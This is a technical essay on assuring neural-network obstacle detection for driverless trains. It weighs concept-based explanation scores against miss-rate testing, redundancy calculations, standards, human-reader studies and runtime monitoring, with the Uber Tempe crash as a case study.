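- If the sets differ in a few features that people can describe, such as night instead of day, the network has a simple performance problem. The matching goal is that it performs safely throughout an approximate description of the domain, and the engineer argues over all relevant attributes and combinations.
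- If the sets differ in ways that people barely notice, such as slight noise, the problem is one of robustness. The goal is stability under deliberate attacks, changes to the sensors and realistic disturbances.
- If an engineer can construct the failing cases from a logical rule, the fault lies in the network's internal concepts or logic. Schwalbe's example is a network that doesn't associate heads with people, and so misses anyone who is hidden except for the head.

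Concept evidence belongs mainly to the goal about internal concepts and logic, which the template divides into four smaller goals:

| | Stated in advance | Extracted from the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts** | The network uses the relevant concepts that engineers have listed. | The concepts that engineers find in the network are relevant to the task. |
| **Logic** | The network respects known rules, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". | The rules that engineers find in the network are correct. |

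For the lower right goal, Schwalbe and two colleagues trained a set of human-readable rules to imitate a network, with the outputs of concept probes as the rules' input. The rules closely reproduced the network's behaviour. However, an inspector can approve the rules and still miss faults in the network, because the two may differ in exactly the rare cases that matter.

The upper left goal requires the network to *use* the listed concepts, not merely encode them, so a manufacturer who follows the template should attach a dependence test as well as a probe score.

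Weather is also hard to assign to one goal, because Schwalbe lists rain both as a describable feature on which performance may drop and as a realistic disturbance that the network should withstand. The manufacturer can use the same rain test to support both goals, but an assessor shouldn't count it as two independent pieces of evidence.

Schwalbe lists what her methods leave open, including whether the data represent the domain, how to choose test cases, and what happens when engineers compress a finished network to fit the vehicle's computer. If the manufacturer computes concept scores on the original network but installs the compressed one, the scores describe a different network from the one the train uses.

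### The safety case from safe.trAIn

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, present the method that guided the safety case of safe.trAIn, the German project on a driverless regional train. A "concern" is an underlying issue specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. The method has four steps:

1. A team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts lists the concerns that apply to the system.
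2. The team breaks each concern down into concrete goals. "Lack of robustness" is too general to measure, but "robust against fog" is not.
3. For each goal, the team writes a verifiable requirement, which the evidence either meets or fails.
4. Engineers apply metrics at the appropriate stage of development, correct whatever fails and measure again.

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate this on one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. Its training and test data include artificial images, so one concern is that the network may treat these differently from real ones. The first requirement compares performance, using the mean IoU:

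|mIoU(real) − mIoU(artificial)| ≤ *ε*₁

They consider this insufficient because the result depends heavily on which images the team happens to compare. They therefore add a requirement about the inside of the network. Engineers record the activations for both sets of images and measure the distance Δ between the two distributions:

Δ(activations for real images, activations for artificial images) ≤ *ε*₂

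This is a useful precedent for concept scores because it uses evidence from inside a network alongside a performance test in a safety argument for a train. However, it does not use named concepts, so if Δ is too large, the engineer learns that the network processes the two sets differently, but not whether the cause is the rendering of the gravel, the sky or the rails.

Schnitzer and colleagues do not give values for *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ either, leaving them to the expert team. They warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, since its effect on the whole train may be unclear. They also state that addressing every concern does not provide an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

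Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report how far the project got. It produced an example safety case for a driverless regional train, limited to certain functions and AI-specific aspects, and had it assessed. The list for the obstacle detector contained 22 concerns. For many of them, the project identified suitable methods, such as tests of robustness, checks of the data or documented reviews. For four, it could not demonstrate that it had dealt with them:

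- **Artificial images:** the project had a theoretical argument but could not show that the gap to real images was harmless. This is the concern for which the activation comparison was meant to provide evidence.
- **Corner cases:** engineers would need a method for finding the unusual situations in an ODD, and a reliable detector for situations unlike the training data.
- **Uncertainty:** the project did not address this topic.
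- **Data drift:** methods for noticing changes during operation exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

The project dismissed "concept drift", a change over time in what the network has to recognise, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That seems hasty, since electric scooters changed what a person on a road looks like to a detector within a few years, without any change in human bodies.

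Zeller and Schnitzer count "lack of explainability", number 15 on the list, among the concerns for which many methods exist. They refer to a general review of explanation techniques but name no particular technique, threshold or result. Transparency is a separate concern, which requires documentation and a user manual that describes the basics of how the model reaches its decisions. According to Thomas and Conrad, "sufficient understanding of the causalities of functional behavior" was also one of the five pillars of the project's argument, along with adapted processes, redundancy, testing and monitoring. Explanation was therefore a recognised part of the safety case, but the published account doesn't show what evidence was used for it.

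### What the standards ask for

A manufacturer would have less to argue about if a standard specified which explanations count. The documents most relevant to cars and trains do not go that far:

| Document | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough, for instance when it meets unexpected input. It is not specific to neural networks. |
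| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Describes how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles, in four phases: choice and design of the AI system, data, safety analysis, and testing. It does not specify the safety requirements that the AI must fulfil. |
| UL 4600 | Covers the safety of autonomous products, with general recommendations on model choice, performance, data, robustness and changes after release. |
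| EN 50126 | Sets the general safety process for railways, without addressing how to develop or assure learned models. |
| EN 50716:2023 | Covers railway software. An annex describes the challenges of AI in general terms but gives no guidance on approving it. |

The entries for ISO 21448 and UL 4600 follow Schwalbe (2022), who used a 2019 draft of ISO 21448. The other entries follow Zeller and Schnitzer and Thomas and Conrad, as of 2025. None of these accounts mentions a standard that names concept-based explanation as evidence. A manufacturer may still submit it, since a safety case can contain any relevant evidence, but would have to justify the method and the pass mark without a standard to rely on.

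The situation had changed little by September 2026, judging by a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write that railways use AI only for functions that are not critical to safety. This excludes obstacle detection, for example, because lives are at stake. They write that existing laws and standards do not yet provide clear guidelines for safety-critical AI on railways. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety, offers interim guidance while a more detailed document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development.

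They describe explanation methods in everyday railway use, for example in systems that recognise trackside signals or classify wheel damage from pictures, where the methods help engineers find faults and understand individual predictions. For safety-critical work, however, they regard an explanation computed after training as "a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reality". Their example is a method that assigns importance to each input of a model and can mislead when the inputs are correlated. Concept vectors have the same weakness when "child" and "level crossing" occur together.

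The recommended alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree. This is sound advice for a function with a few dozen inputs, but it rules out camera-based obstacle detection, because nobody has a readable model that finds a child among six million pixel values. In a concept bottleneck model, only the second half, which maps concepts to the output, is readable. The regional train's perception system therefore has to use an imperfectly explained network if it uses one at all.

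ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terminology, defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors that influence a system's results in a way people can understand. By this definition, a dependence score is an explanation, but an encoding score alone is not.

### A branch for "child in darkness"

Thomas and Conrad list typical safety goals for driverless trains, including recognising people who unintentionally enter the space the train needs to pass and avoiding unjustified emergency braking. A branch for "child in darkness" belongs under the first goal. The version below uses the invented figures from the coverage section and an invented limit of 10%.

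| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | In darkness, the detector misses at most 10% of children on the track in each kind of weather, at the distance where the train has to start braking. |
| **Context** | A child is a person under 1.30 metres. Darkness means less than 1 lux, with the headlights on. The train runs on sight. The branch applies to one version of the detector and one type of camera. |
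| **Strategy** | Argue separately for clear weather, rain, fog and snow. |
| **Performance evidence** | Miss rates of 4% in clear weather, 7% in rain, 38% in fog and 9% in snow. |
| **Concept evidence** | A probe for "child" scores 0.90 in clear weather, rain and snow, and 0.54 in fog. Removing the child from an image ends the alarm, and changing the child's clothing does not. |
| **Assumptions** | The labels are correct, the test images resemble the line at night, and the headlights are clean and working. |

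The context needs its own evidence, because a branch about children in darkness is of little use if the ODD omits something else that happens at night. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiß, Zeller et al., 2024) describes a method for this part of the argument, which safe.trAIn used to address the concern that the ODD might be inadequate.

The goal fails in fog regardless of the concept evidence. The manufacturer can improve the detector or exclude the combination of darkness and fog from the ODD. If it excludes them, the train needs a reliable way to recognise fog at night and a rule for what to do when fog forms between stations.

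The result for snow is less clear. If the test contained 200 children and the detector missed 18, the miss rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%. The probe's score of 0.90 can't be used to decide whether the true rate is above or below 10%, because this probe's scores don't track miss rates closely enough. The manufacturer needs more images of children in snow at night.

Concept evidence is more useful for questioning the good results. The children in the tests on a dark railway line probably wore reflective strips as a safety precaution. The miss rate of 4% in clear weather may then be correct for children with strips but far too low for children without them. Editing the strips out of the images would reveal this, and so might finding neurons in the network that represent reflective material and contribute to "obstacle". More images from the same test sessions would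 not help. In GSN, this evidence belongs to the assurance claim point on the link between the test report and the goal.

An honest branch also states in advance which findings would defeat it:

| Finding | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| The miss rate in one kind of weather is above 10%. | The goal for that weather. |
| Without reflective strips, the detector misses most of the children. | The step from the test results to ordinary children. |
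| The alarm continues after an editor has removed the child from the image. | The claim that the child caused the alarm. |
| The probe scores almost as well on a network with random weights. | The probe's score as evidence, but not the test results. |
| The test images come from the same stretches of line as the training images. | Both the miss rates and the scores, until engineers repeat them on other stretches. |
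| Engineers have retrained or compressed the detector since the tests. | All measurements, until engineers repeat them on the new version. |

This table omits low probe scores because they don't defeat the goal. A low score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the detector lacks the concept.

The branch also needs a counterpart under the goal about unjustified braking, because a detector that reported an obstacle in every dark image would miss no children in those images but would cause unjustified braking.

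### How people read concept explanations

Some of this evidence consists of sets of images that activate the network in a similar way, and an assessor has to decide what the images have in common. Experiments at TU Dresden tested how well people do this with railway scenes. The AI was simulated in every case, so the researchers knew exactly what each explanation was supposed to reveal.

In Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, 33 participants each judged 60 images of people near railway tracks. They saw whether the AI had classified the scene as dangerous, and stated whether they agreed. They then saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and rated how well it had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. For a person walking on the track, the snippets could show:

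- other people walking on tracks (precise);
- people doing various things on tracks (generalisation);
- people standing on tracks (wrong action);
- people walking in various places (wrong relation to the track);
- people who only wore similar clothes (irrelevant).

| Snippets | Mean rating, all trials | AI warned of danger, participant agreed | AI saw no danger, participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
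| Precise | 62.8 | 90.8 | 33.1 |
| Generalisation | 54.8 | 78.5 | 25.7 |
| Wrong action | 56.6 | 81.3 | 33.1 |
| Wrong relation | 39.9 | 65.9 | 23.0 |
| Irrelevant | 31.9 | 44.3 | 14.4 |

Encouragingly, participants noticed when the snippets left out the relation to the track. But they didn't distinguish an AI that had sensibly generalised over actions from one that systematically recognised the wrong action. The AI's decision also affected the ratings a great deal. An AI that warned correctly because of someone's clothes was rated higher (44.3) than one that recognised the scene precisely but missed the danger (33.1). This may be reasonable, because the question was about the AI's whole job and participants could weigh decision and explanation as they liked. For an assessor, though, the explanation based on clothes should be more alarming, because it reveals a fault that can't be seen from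 the correct warning alone.

Müller also had participants describe each set of snippets in a few words. When the snippets shared only clothing with the classified image, just 42% of the descriptions mentioned a surface feature such as clothing. Many people wrote something like "person" instead. An assessor who described a set of people in orange vests that way would miss the fault that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

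Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, directly tested reliance on an irrelevant feature with 59 participants, who each completed 128 trials. Each explanation consisted of five images. If the AI supposedly relied on a feature, all five images shared that feature with the classified scene. Otherwise, the feature varied across the images. The researchers warned participants in the instruction video that explanations too similar to the scene raise doubts about whether the AI will cope with other images.

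| Feature | Mean rating, feature kept the same | Mean rating, feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background was irrelevant to the danger, so a careful reader should have given lower ratings when it stayed the same. On average, varying the background made no significant difference to the ratings. Forty of the 59 participants were practically indifferent to it, 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred a varied one. When the distance from the track varied, participants on average preferred the background to stay the same, as though that made up for the variation in distance.

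A third study, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), simulated audits without concept explanations. Participants watched short image sequences in which an AI highlighted the people it had detected, and then rated its performance. The instructions stated that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess risk. Even so, the position of a missed person relative to the track influenced the ratings more than any other factor. Ratings that reflect both detection performance and the danger of a miss are unreliable evidence for a claim about detection alone, even though a miss on the track is worse for the train as a whole than a miss on the platform.

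The participants came from a university's pool of volunteers, and professional assessors with more time and training may do better. Until someone has tested assessors, a manufacturer shouldn't rely on them to spot a shortcut unaided. It could ask them to write down everything the images have in common before they learn what the AI decided, and give them a list of features that should not matter, such as background and clothing. It could also mix in explanations with a known fault and report how many of these the assessors found.

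### Evidence or diagnosis

The best argument for admitting concept scores as evidence comes from a gap in the existing standards. For conventional software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Thomas and Conrad explain that this fails for a neural network because its behaviour depends on many trained parameters, and nobody can assign a particular parameter to the requirement "detect children".

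One proposed partial solution is to divide the ODD into very small parts, called micro-ODDs, for instance "child, darkness, snow, 50 to 100 metres". Engineers would specify the correct behaviour for each and illustrate it with example images. Explanation methods would then identify the parts of the network that contribute to that behaviour. Unlike a test report, this would let an assessor trace each requirement to those parts, and let engineers check after each retraining whether the connection still exists.

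Concept scores can also reveal faults early. A probe needs perhaps a few hundred images, so engineers can examine a network long before they have enough recordings to estimate a low miss rate. In Schwalbe's experiments, networks that represented concepts more clearly also tended to perform better. She treats this only as grounds for a conjecture, but it suggests that the scores measure something relevant.

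However, the proposed tracing would work only from requirements to neurons. A method may find neurons that help detect children in snow, but other neurons may also contribute, and the same neurons may serve dozens of other requirements. Engineers find unintended functions in ordinary software by tracing every part back to a requirement, which looks even less realistic for a neural network. When Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 image classes, every class had relevant neurons that matched no expected concept. Thomas and Conrad claim only that explanation methods could solve the problem "at least partially", and they report no trial.

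The case for using the scores only for diagnosis is therefore stronger at present. When they are used this way, a false alarm wastes some engineering time, and a missed fault leaves the safety case no weaker than it was without the scores. When they are used as evidence for approval, an undeserved high score can lead an assessor to accept a detector that would otherwise have needed more tests. No standard sets a pass mark that would limit this risk, and the experiments in Dresden suggest that people may not notice when an explanation shows the wrong thing.

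Even if concept scores are used only for diagnosis, the manufacturer should disclose the results. A finding that the detector relies on reflective strips, for example, weakens the claim about children in darkness and belongs in the safety case, even if a good score would not have been accepted as support for that claim. Otherwise a manufacturer could compute scores for every entry, publish the favourable ones and describe the rest as internal diagnosis. A fair rule would require the manufacturer to register its planned concept tests with the assessor beforehand and report all the results. Favourable results could support the narrow claim that the detector responds to the child rather than to something else in the image, provided that the tests included interventions and controls, but they should not reduce the number of detection tests the assessor requires.

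## What concept scores cannot show about safety

Suppose every entry in the regional train's ODD had a good concept score, and experiments had confirmed that the detector's output depends on the right concepts. The assessor would still not know how often the detector misses a child, what it does with an object that nobody listed, whether the results will hold next winter, or whether the train stops in time. These are all gaps in premise 5, the step from coverage to safety.

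### How many trials a miss rate needs

A probe accuracy of 0.90 doesn't imply that the detector has a miss rate of 10%, because the accuracy measures the probe's mistakes and not the detector's. To establish an upper limit on the miss rate, the manufacturer has to test the detector on scenes with children on the track and count how many it misses.

If the detector misses a child with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below *p* if this chance is at most 5%:

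(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is close to 3/*p*. The last column shows the total if each of the train's 72 cells needs its own demonstration:

| Claimed miss probability | Trials without a miss | Total for 72 cells |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 | 2,088 |
| below 1% | 299 | 21,528 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 215,640 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,156,832 |

A single miss raises the number of trials needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,740. The totals give 95% confidence in each cell separately, not in all 72 together. If every cell were just over the limit, three or four would probably still pass by luck. For 95% confidence in the whole set, each cell needs about 7,270 trials, or 523,000 in total.

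The trials have to be independent, so a hundred video frames of the same dummy in the same place count as roughly one trial. The manufacturer cannot run 2,995 trials with real children on a railway line in darkness and fog, so it will have to use dummies, simulation or edited images, and argue separately that the detector responds to them as it does to real children.

A test set for a concept probe is much smaller. Even if the detector found every child in 200 independent probe images, this would show only that its miss probability is below about 1.5%.

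### Redundant detectors and the Bremen calculation

Railway engineers usually state safety targets per hour of operation. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, set such a target for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. Its tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours, which corresponds to SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety integrity levels.

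They justify this level by arguing that a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's. The regional train carries passengers, so it may need a stricter target. The argument does not apply to a child on the track, because the danger to the child does not depend on what the train carries.

The design doesn't require any single detector to be very good. Each module has two channels with separate cameras and processors, one using a neural network and the other preferably using conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three modules work in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

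Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, that the misses are independent, and that the train meets an obstacle or degraded camera images twice a day. The hazard rate is then

(2/24) × (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is about 300 times better than the target. A single module would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a thousand times too high. (The paper itself gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the single module, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system is already certifiable, although under UL 4600 rather than the older European railway standards alone.

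The conclusion depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to all six channels, perhaps because it is the same colour as the gravel, the hazard rate is at least 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 80 times the target. To meet the target, all six channels may jointly miss at most one obstacle in about 830,000. Demonstrating that directly, by the formula above, would take about 2.5 million independent trials without a joint miss.

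Gleirscher and colleagues propose using an explanation method to test whether two perception channels are independent. The method finds the pixels in each test image that were essential to each channel's output, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This is a rare example of explanations with a defined role in a quantitative safety argument for trains, but the test isn't convincing. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test could reject a good pair. Two channels could also pass the test by relying on different pixels and still both miss the same obstacle, such as a child in a dark coat.

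Counting joint misses would be more direct. In 10,000 images of obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% should both miss about 16. If they both miss 100, they aren't independent, whatever the pixel maps show. But 10,000 images are too few to confirm that all six channels are independent, because six independent channels should all miss the same obstacle only once in about 244 million cases. Concept tests could help here. If changing an orange vest to grey makes several channels fail, they share a weakness, and the manufacturer can't simply multiply their miss rates.

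Weather is another weakness the channels share. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise when dense fog has made its images unusable and to stop the train. Lighter fog remains a problem because all the cameras still deliver plausible images but show the child only faintly.

Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each of the six channels independently detected a nonexistent obstacle in 2% of decisions on an empty track (an invented figure), at least one would do so in 11% of decisions, and the train would brake each time.

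### Whether similar scores allow fewer tests

In a longer report on the same design, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how many images it would take to confirm the assumed miss rate of 4%. They want 99.9% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the measured one. The margin of error *e* for *n* images is approximately

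*e* = 1/(2*n*) + 3.09 · √(0.04 × 0.96 / *n*)

and it falls to 0.001 at 367,702 images. That is for one channel over the whole ODD. Repeating it for each of the 72 cells would take about 26 million images.

A manufacturer could reduce testing by pooling trials across the 12 combinations of light and weather. If the detector misses children equally often in all of them, 2,995 trials spread over the 12 combinations would support the 0.1% claim, instead of 2,995 for each. The manufacturer might use concept scores to justify pooling. If the activations for a child at dusk were identical to those for a child in daylight, all later layers would compute the same output, so very similar activations make similar miss rates plausible.

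However, a concept score describes a typical image, so it may not reflect the one failure in a thousand images that produces a miss rate of 0.1%. In the coverage example, the probe for "child" scored 0.90 in all nine cells without fog, although their miss rates ranged from 1% to 9%. Pooling those cells because their scores were equal would have hidden this ninefold difference.

Pooling can also hide a high miss rate in the cell that matters most. Suppose the manufacturer runs 250 trials in each of the 12 cells, and the detector misses 0.5% of children in darkness and fog but none in the other cells. It then has a 29% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without a miss. The pooled claim would be true, since the unweighted average miss rate over the 12 cells is about 0.04%, but the rate in darkness and fog would be five times the 0.1% limit.

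Peleska and colleagues share Ryan and McDermid's doubts about human-defined categories. They point out that choosing many kinds of obstacle doesn't guarantee that the samples are independent, or that the tests exercise all the relevant parts of the network. They propose grouping images by the network's behaviour instead. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed step by step into the other without the network's answer ever changing.

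Testers then draw random images until they have several from every known class. The longer they continue without finding a new class, the smaller the probability that an unknown one remains. To be safe, Peleska and colleagues count any unknown class as a miss. Their example uses invented data with 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms, where each class contains about 0.012% of the images. Testers would need about 53,000 images on average to get at least one from every class.

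Pooling images by class is better justified than pooling them by concept score, because the network gives all images in a class the same answer by definition. But the manufacturer would have to compute the classes reliably for a full-size obstacle detector, and a different network would have different classes.

Until then, it is safer to use concept scores only as a reason not to pool cells. If the score for "child" falls sharply in fog, the foggy cells need separate tests. If it stays the same, the manufacturer still needs measured miss rates to show that the cells can be pooled.

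### Objects that nobody listed

None of the train's six object entries covers a shopping trolley, a mattress or a boulder on the track. Nobody has collected concept images for these objects, so they have no scores, and a report could show full coverage of the list whether or not the detector recognised them.

One answer is to look for anything unfamiliar instead of naming every possible object. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, developed a method called PROWL for this purpose, partly with funding from safe.trAIn. It needs no training on railway images, and it works as follows:

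1. An expert lists the object classes that belong to the ODD.
2. For each class, engineers provide about 5 to 20 example objects with masks. DINOv2, a network that learned from 142 million images without labels, computes features for each object, and the average over the object becomes a prototype, a reference vector for the class.
3. The software compares each position in a new image with all the prototypes and keeps the highest similarity *v*.
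4. It rescales the similarities and reverses them, so that high values mean unfamiliar: *w* = 1 − (*v* − *v*min)/(*v*max − *v*min).
5. It marks a pixel as unknown if *w* exceeds a threshold, by default 0.55.

If the similarities range from 0.2 to 0.8, a pixel with a similarity of 0.4 has a *w* of 0.67 and counts as unknown. If engineers rescale each image's similarities separately, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel always gets a *w* of 1, so the software would find something unknown even on an empty track.

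An optional further step largely deals with such stray pixels. A second network, CutLER, outlines the objects in the foreground without naming them, and PROWL reports an outlined object as unknown only if most of its pixels are. The table compares the two versions with Maskomaly, a method that relies on a network trained with labelled street scenes. The figures are the overlap (IoU) between marked and true unknown objects:

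| Test images | PROWL, pixels only | PROWL with outlines | Maskomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, mostly large unusual objects | 38% | 75% | 47% |
| Road, artificially inserted objects | 39% | 65% | 24% |
| Road, small obstacles at various distances | 7% | 49% | 9% |
| Railway, artificially inserted objects | 8% | 83% | not tested |
| Sea | 62% | 73% | not tested |

The railway result of 83% is impressive for a method with no railway training, but the objects were edited into photographs, which may make them easier to separate from the scene than real objects. The list of known classes contained only train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. Without the outlines, PROWL also marked vegetation and buildings as unknown because they weren't on the list.

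Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that all the methods did worse on small road obstacles as the obstacles appeared smaller with distance. This result is more relevant to a train that has to see far ahead.

PROWL also can't detect that a familiar object is in a dangerous place. "Pole" and "fence" are on its list, so a pole lying across the rails would probably count as known. The train needs a separate check for anything blocking the track, familiar or not. Unlisted conditions such as low sun reflecting off wet rails are a further problem, because they aren't objects that PROWL could outline.

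PROWL is a separate network, so its results are not evidence that the train's own detector recognises unlisted objects. It could be useful as a second detector during operation, but its own miss rate would have to be measured. The manufacturer could do this with real objects deliberately left off the list, placed at the distance where braking must start. The manufacturer should count whole objects rather than pixels, because large objects can hide a missed small one in a pixel count.

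The manufacturer can use records from the line to estimate how incomplete the list is. If the last 299 objects that staff found on the track all belonged to listed kinds, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 future objects would be of unlisted kinds. This assumes that the records are complete and that future objects will resemble past ones.

### New seasons, cameras and versions

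All of these measurements describe a particular detector on particular images. Some changes affect only part of the evidence:

| Change | What the manufacturer can keep | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New season or new line | The detector and its probes | Scores and miss rates on images from the new conditions |
| New camera or lens | The detector's weights | Scores and miss rates with images from the new camera |
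| Retrained detector | Test images that were not used in training | The probes, all scores and all miss rates |

Retraining requires new probes because the old CAV may represent something else, or nothing in particular, in the new version.

Because a probe needs few images, a manufacturer can recompute the concept scores after every update. If the score for "child" falls from 0.90 to 0.70, engineers can stop the release and investigate. If it stays at 0.90, they still have to measure the new version's miss rate.

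A manufacturer can reuse old test images to test new versions of a model, but not indefinitely. Suppose it tries ten versions, each with a true miss probability of exactly 0.1%, on the same 2,995 trials, and a version passes if it has no misses. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the versions' misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and the manufacturer would be tempted to release that one. The final version therefore needs a test set that nobody used to choose it.

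No test before approval can cover every change in the surroundings, so the train also needs monitoring during operation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor for automated valet parking. The method starts from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces its causes back to measurable conditions, including fog, light, rain and speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, combines these conditions with evidence about the data, the model and the tests. As the car drives, current measurements update both the estimated probability that the object detector is working correctly and the uncertainty of that estimate.

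For the regional train, such a monitor could order a lower speed when fog thickens, without waiting for the detector to miss somebody.

The monitor's own limits need checking too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to learn ODD boundaries from simulated drives. Two of their published rules cover fast driving in heavy rain. If "fog" means visibility in metres, as in their list of conditions, these rules place the car inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would expect the reverse, so someone should review such rules before a vehicle relies on them.

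A monitor also reduces risk only in the situations it detects. In the earlier invented figures, the detector misses 38% of children in darkness and fog. If a monitor stopped the train in 95% of these situations, and the detector's miss rate stayed the same in the remaining 5%, the train would still fail to react to 1.9% of these children. In clear weather, a monitor that measures only the weather would give no warning of a missed child.

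### A pedestrian the car had detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected her well before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian:

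| Seconds before impact | The system's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects her, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser scanner, detects her, and the class becomes "other". |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class alternates between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The class becomes "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | The class returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her. |
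| 1.2 | The class is "bicycle" again, and the system recognises that a collision is imminent. |
| 0.2 | After a built-in delay of one second, the system begins to slow the car and warns the operator. |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (roughly 20 m/s) and was about 110 metres from the object when the sensors first detected it. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 28 metres. This detection would have counted as an early success in a test that measured only whether the sensors had registered an object.

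The misclassification mattered because the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path whenever the class changed. As a result, it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as stationary or misjudged where she was going. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid emergency braking for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while their own system was driving.

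The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety risk assessment and its supervision of operators. At GoA 4, the regional train has no operator on board as a last safeguard.

Concept tests with people pushing bicycles might have shown that the classification was unstable, and engineers could then have looked at what happened each time it changed. But no score for "pedestrian" or "bicycle" would have reflected the discarded positions or the delay before braking.

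The same chain applies to a train. Suppose the regional train travels at 40 km/h, brakes at 0.8 m/s² and takes ten images a second. To avoid stopping for momentary errors, its software brakes only after five detections in a row. A child comes within the detector's range at 100 metres. With independent errors in each image, the average results are:

| Share of images in which the detector finds the child | Average wait for five detections in a row | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed to stop |
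|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 seconds | 92 metres | 77 metres |
| 60% | 3.0 seconds | 67 metres | 77 metres |

Both detectors eventually find the child, but with the second, the train would on average still be moving at about 14 km/h when it reached her. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the actual margins would be smaller. Errors in successive images are also rarely independent, because a coat that blends into the background does so in every frame.

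A manufacturer does not have to offer concept scores as evidence about braking if other branches of the safety case cover speed, tracking and brakes, and the requirements in each branch are specific enough for the others to use. A requirement that the detector find 99% of children is of little use to the brake engineer unless it also specifies the distance, the number of images and the longest permitted gap between detections.

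One way to check that fit is the formal model that Leuschel and colleagues built around an obstacle detector. The model includes the decision to brake. The manufacturer also has to test the assembled system. It can replay recorded approaches through the complete software, and it can run the train towards dummies on a closed track and measure how far from them it stops.
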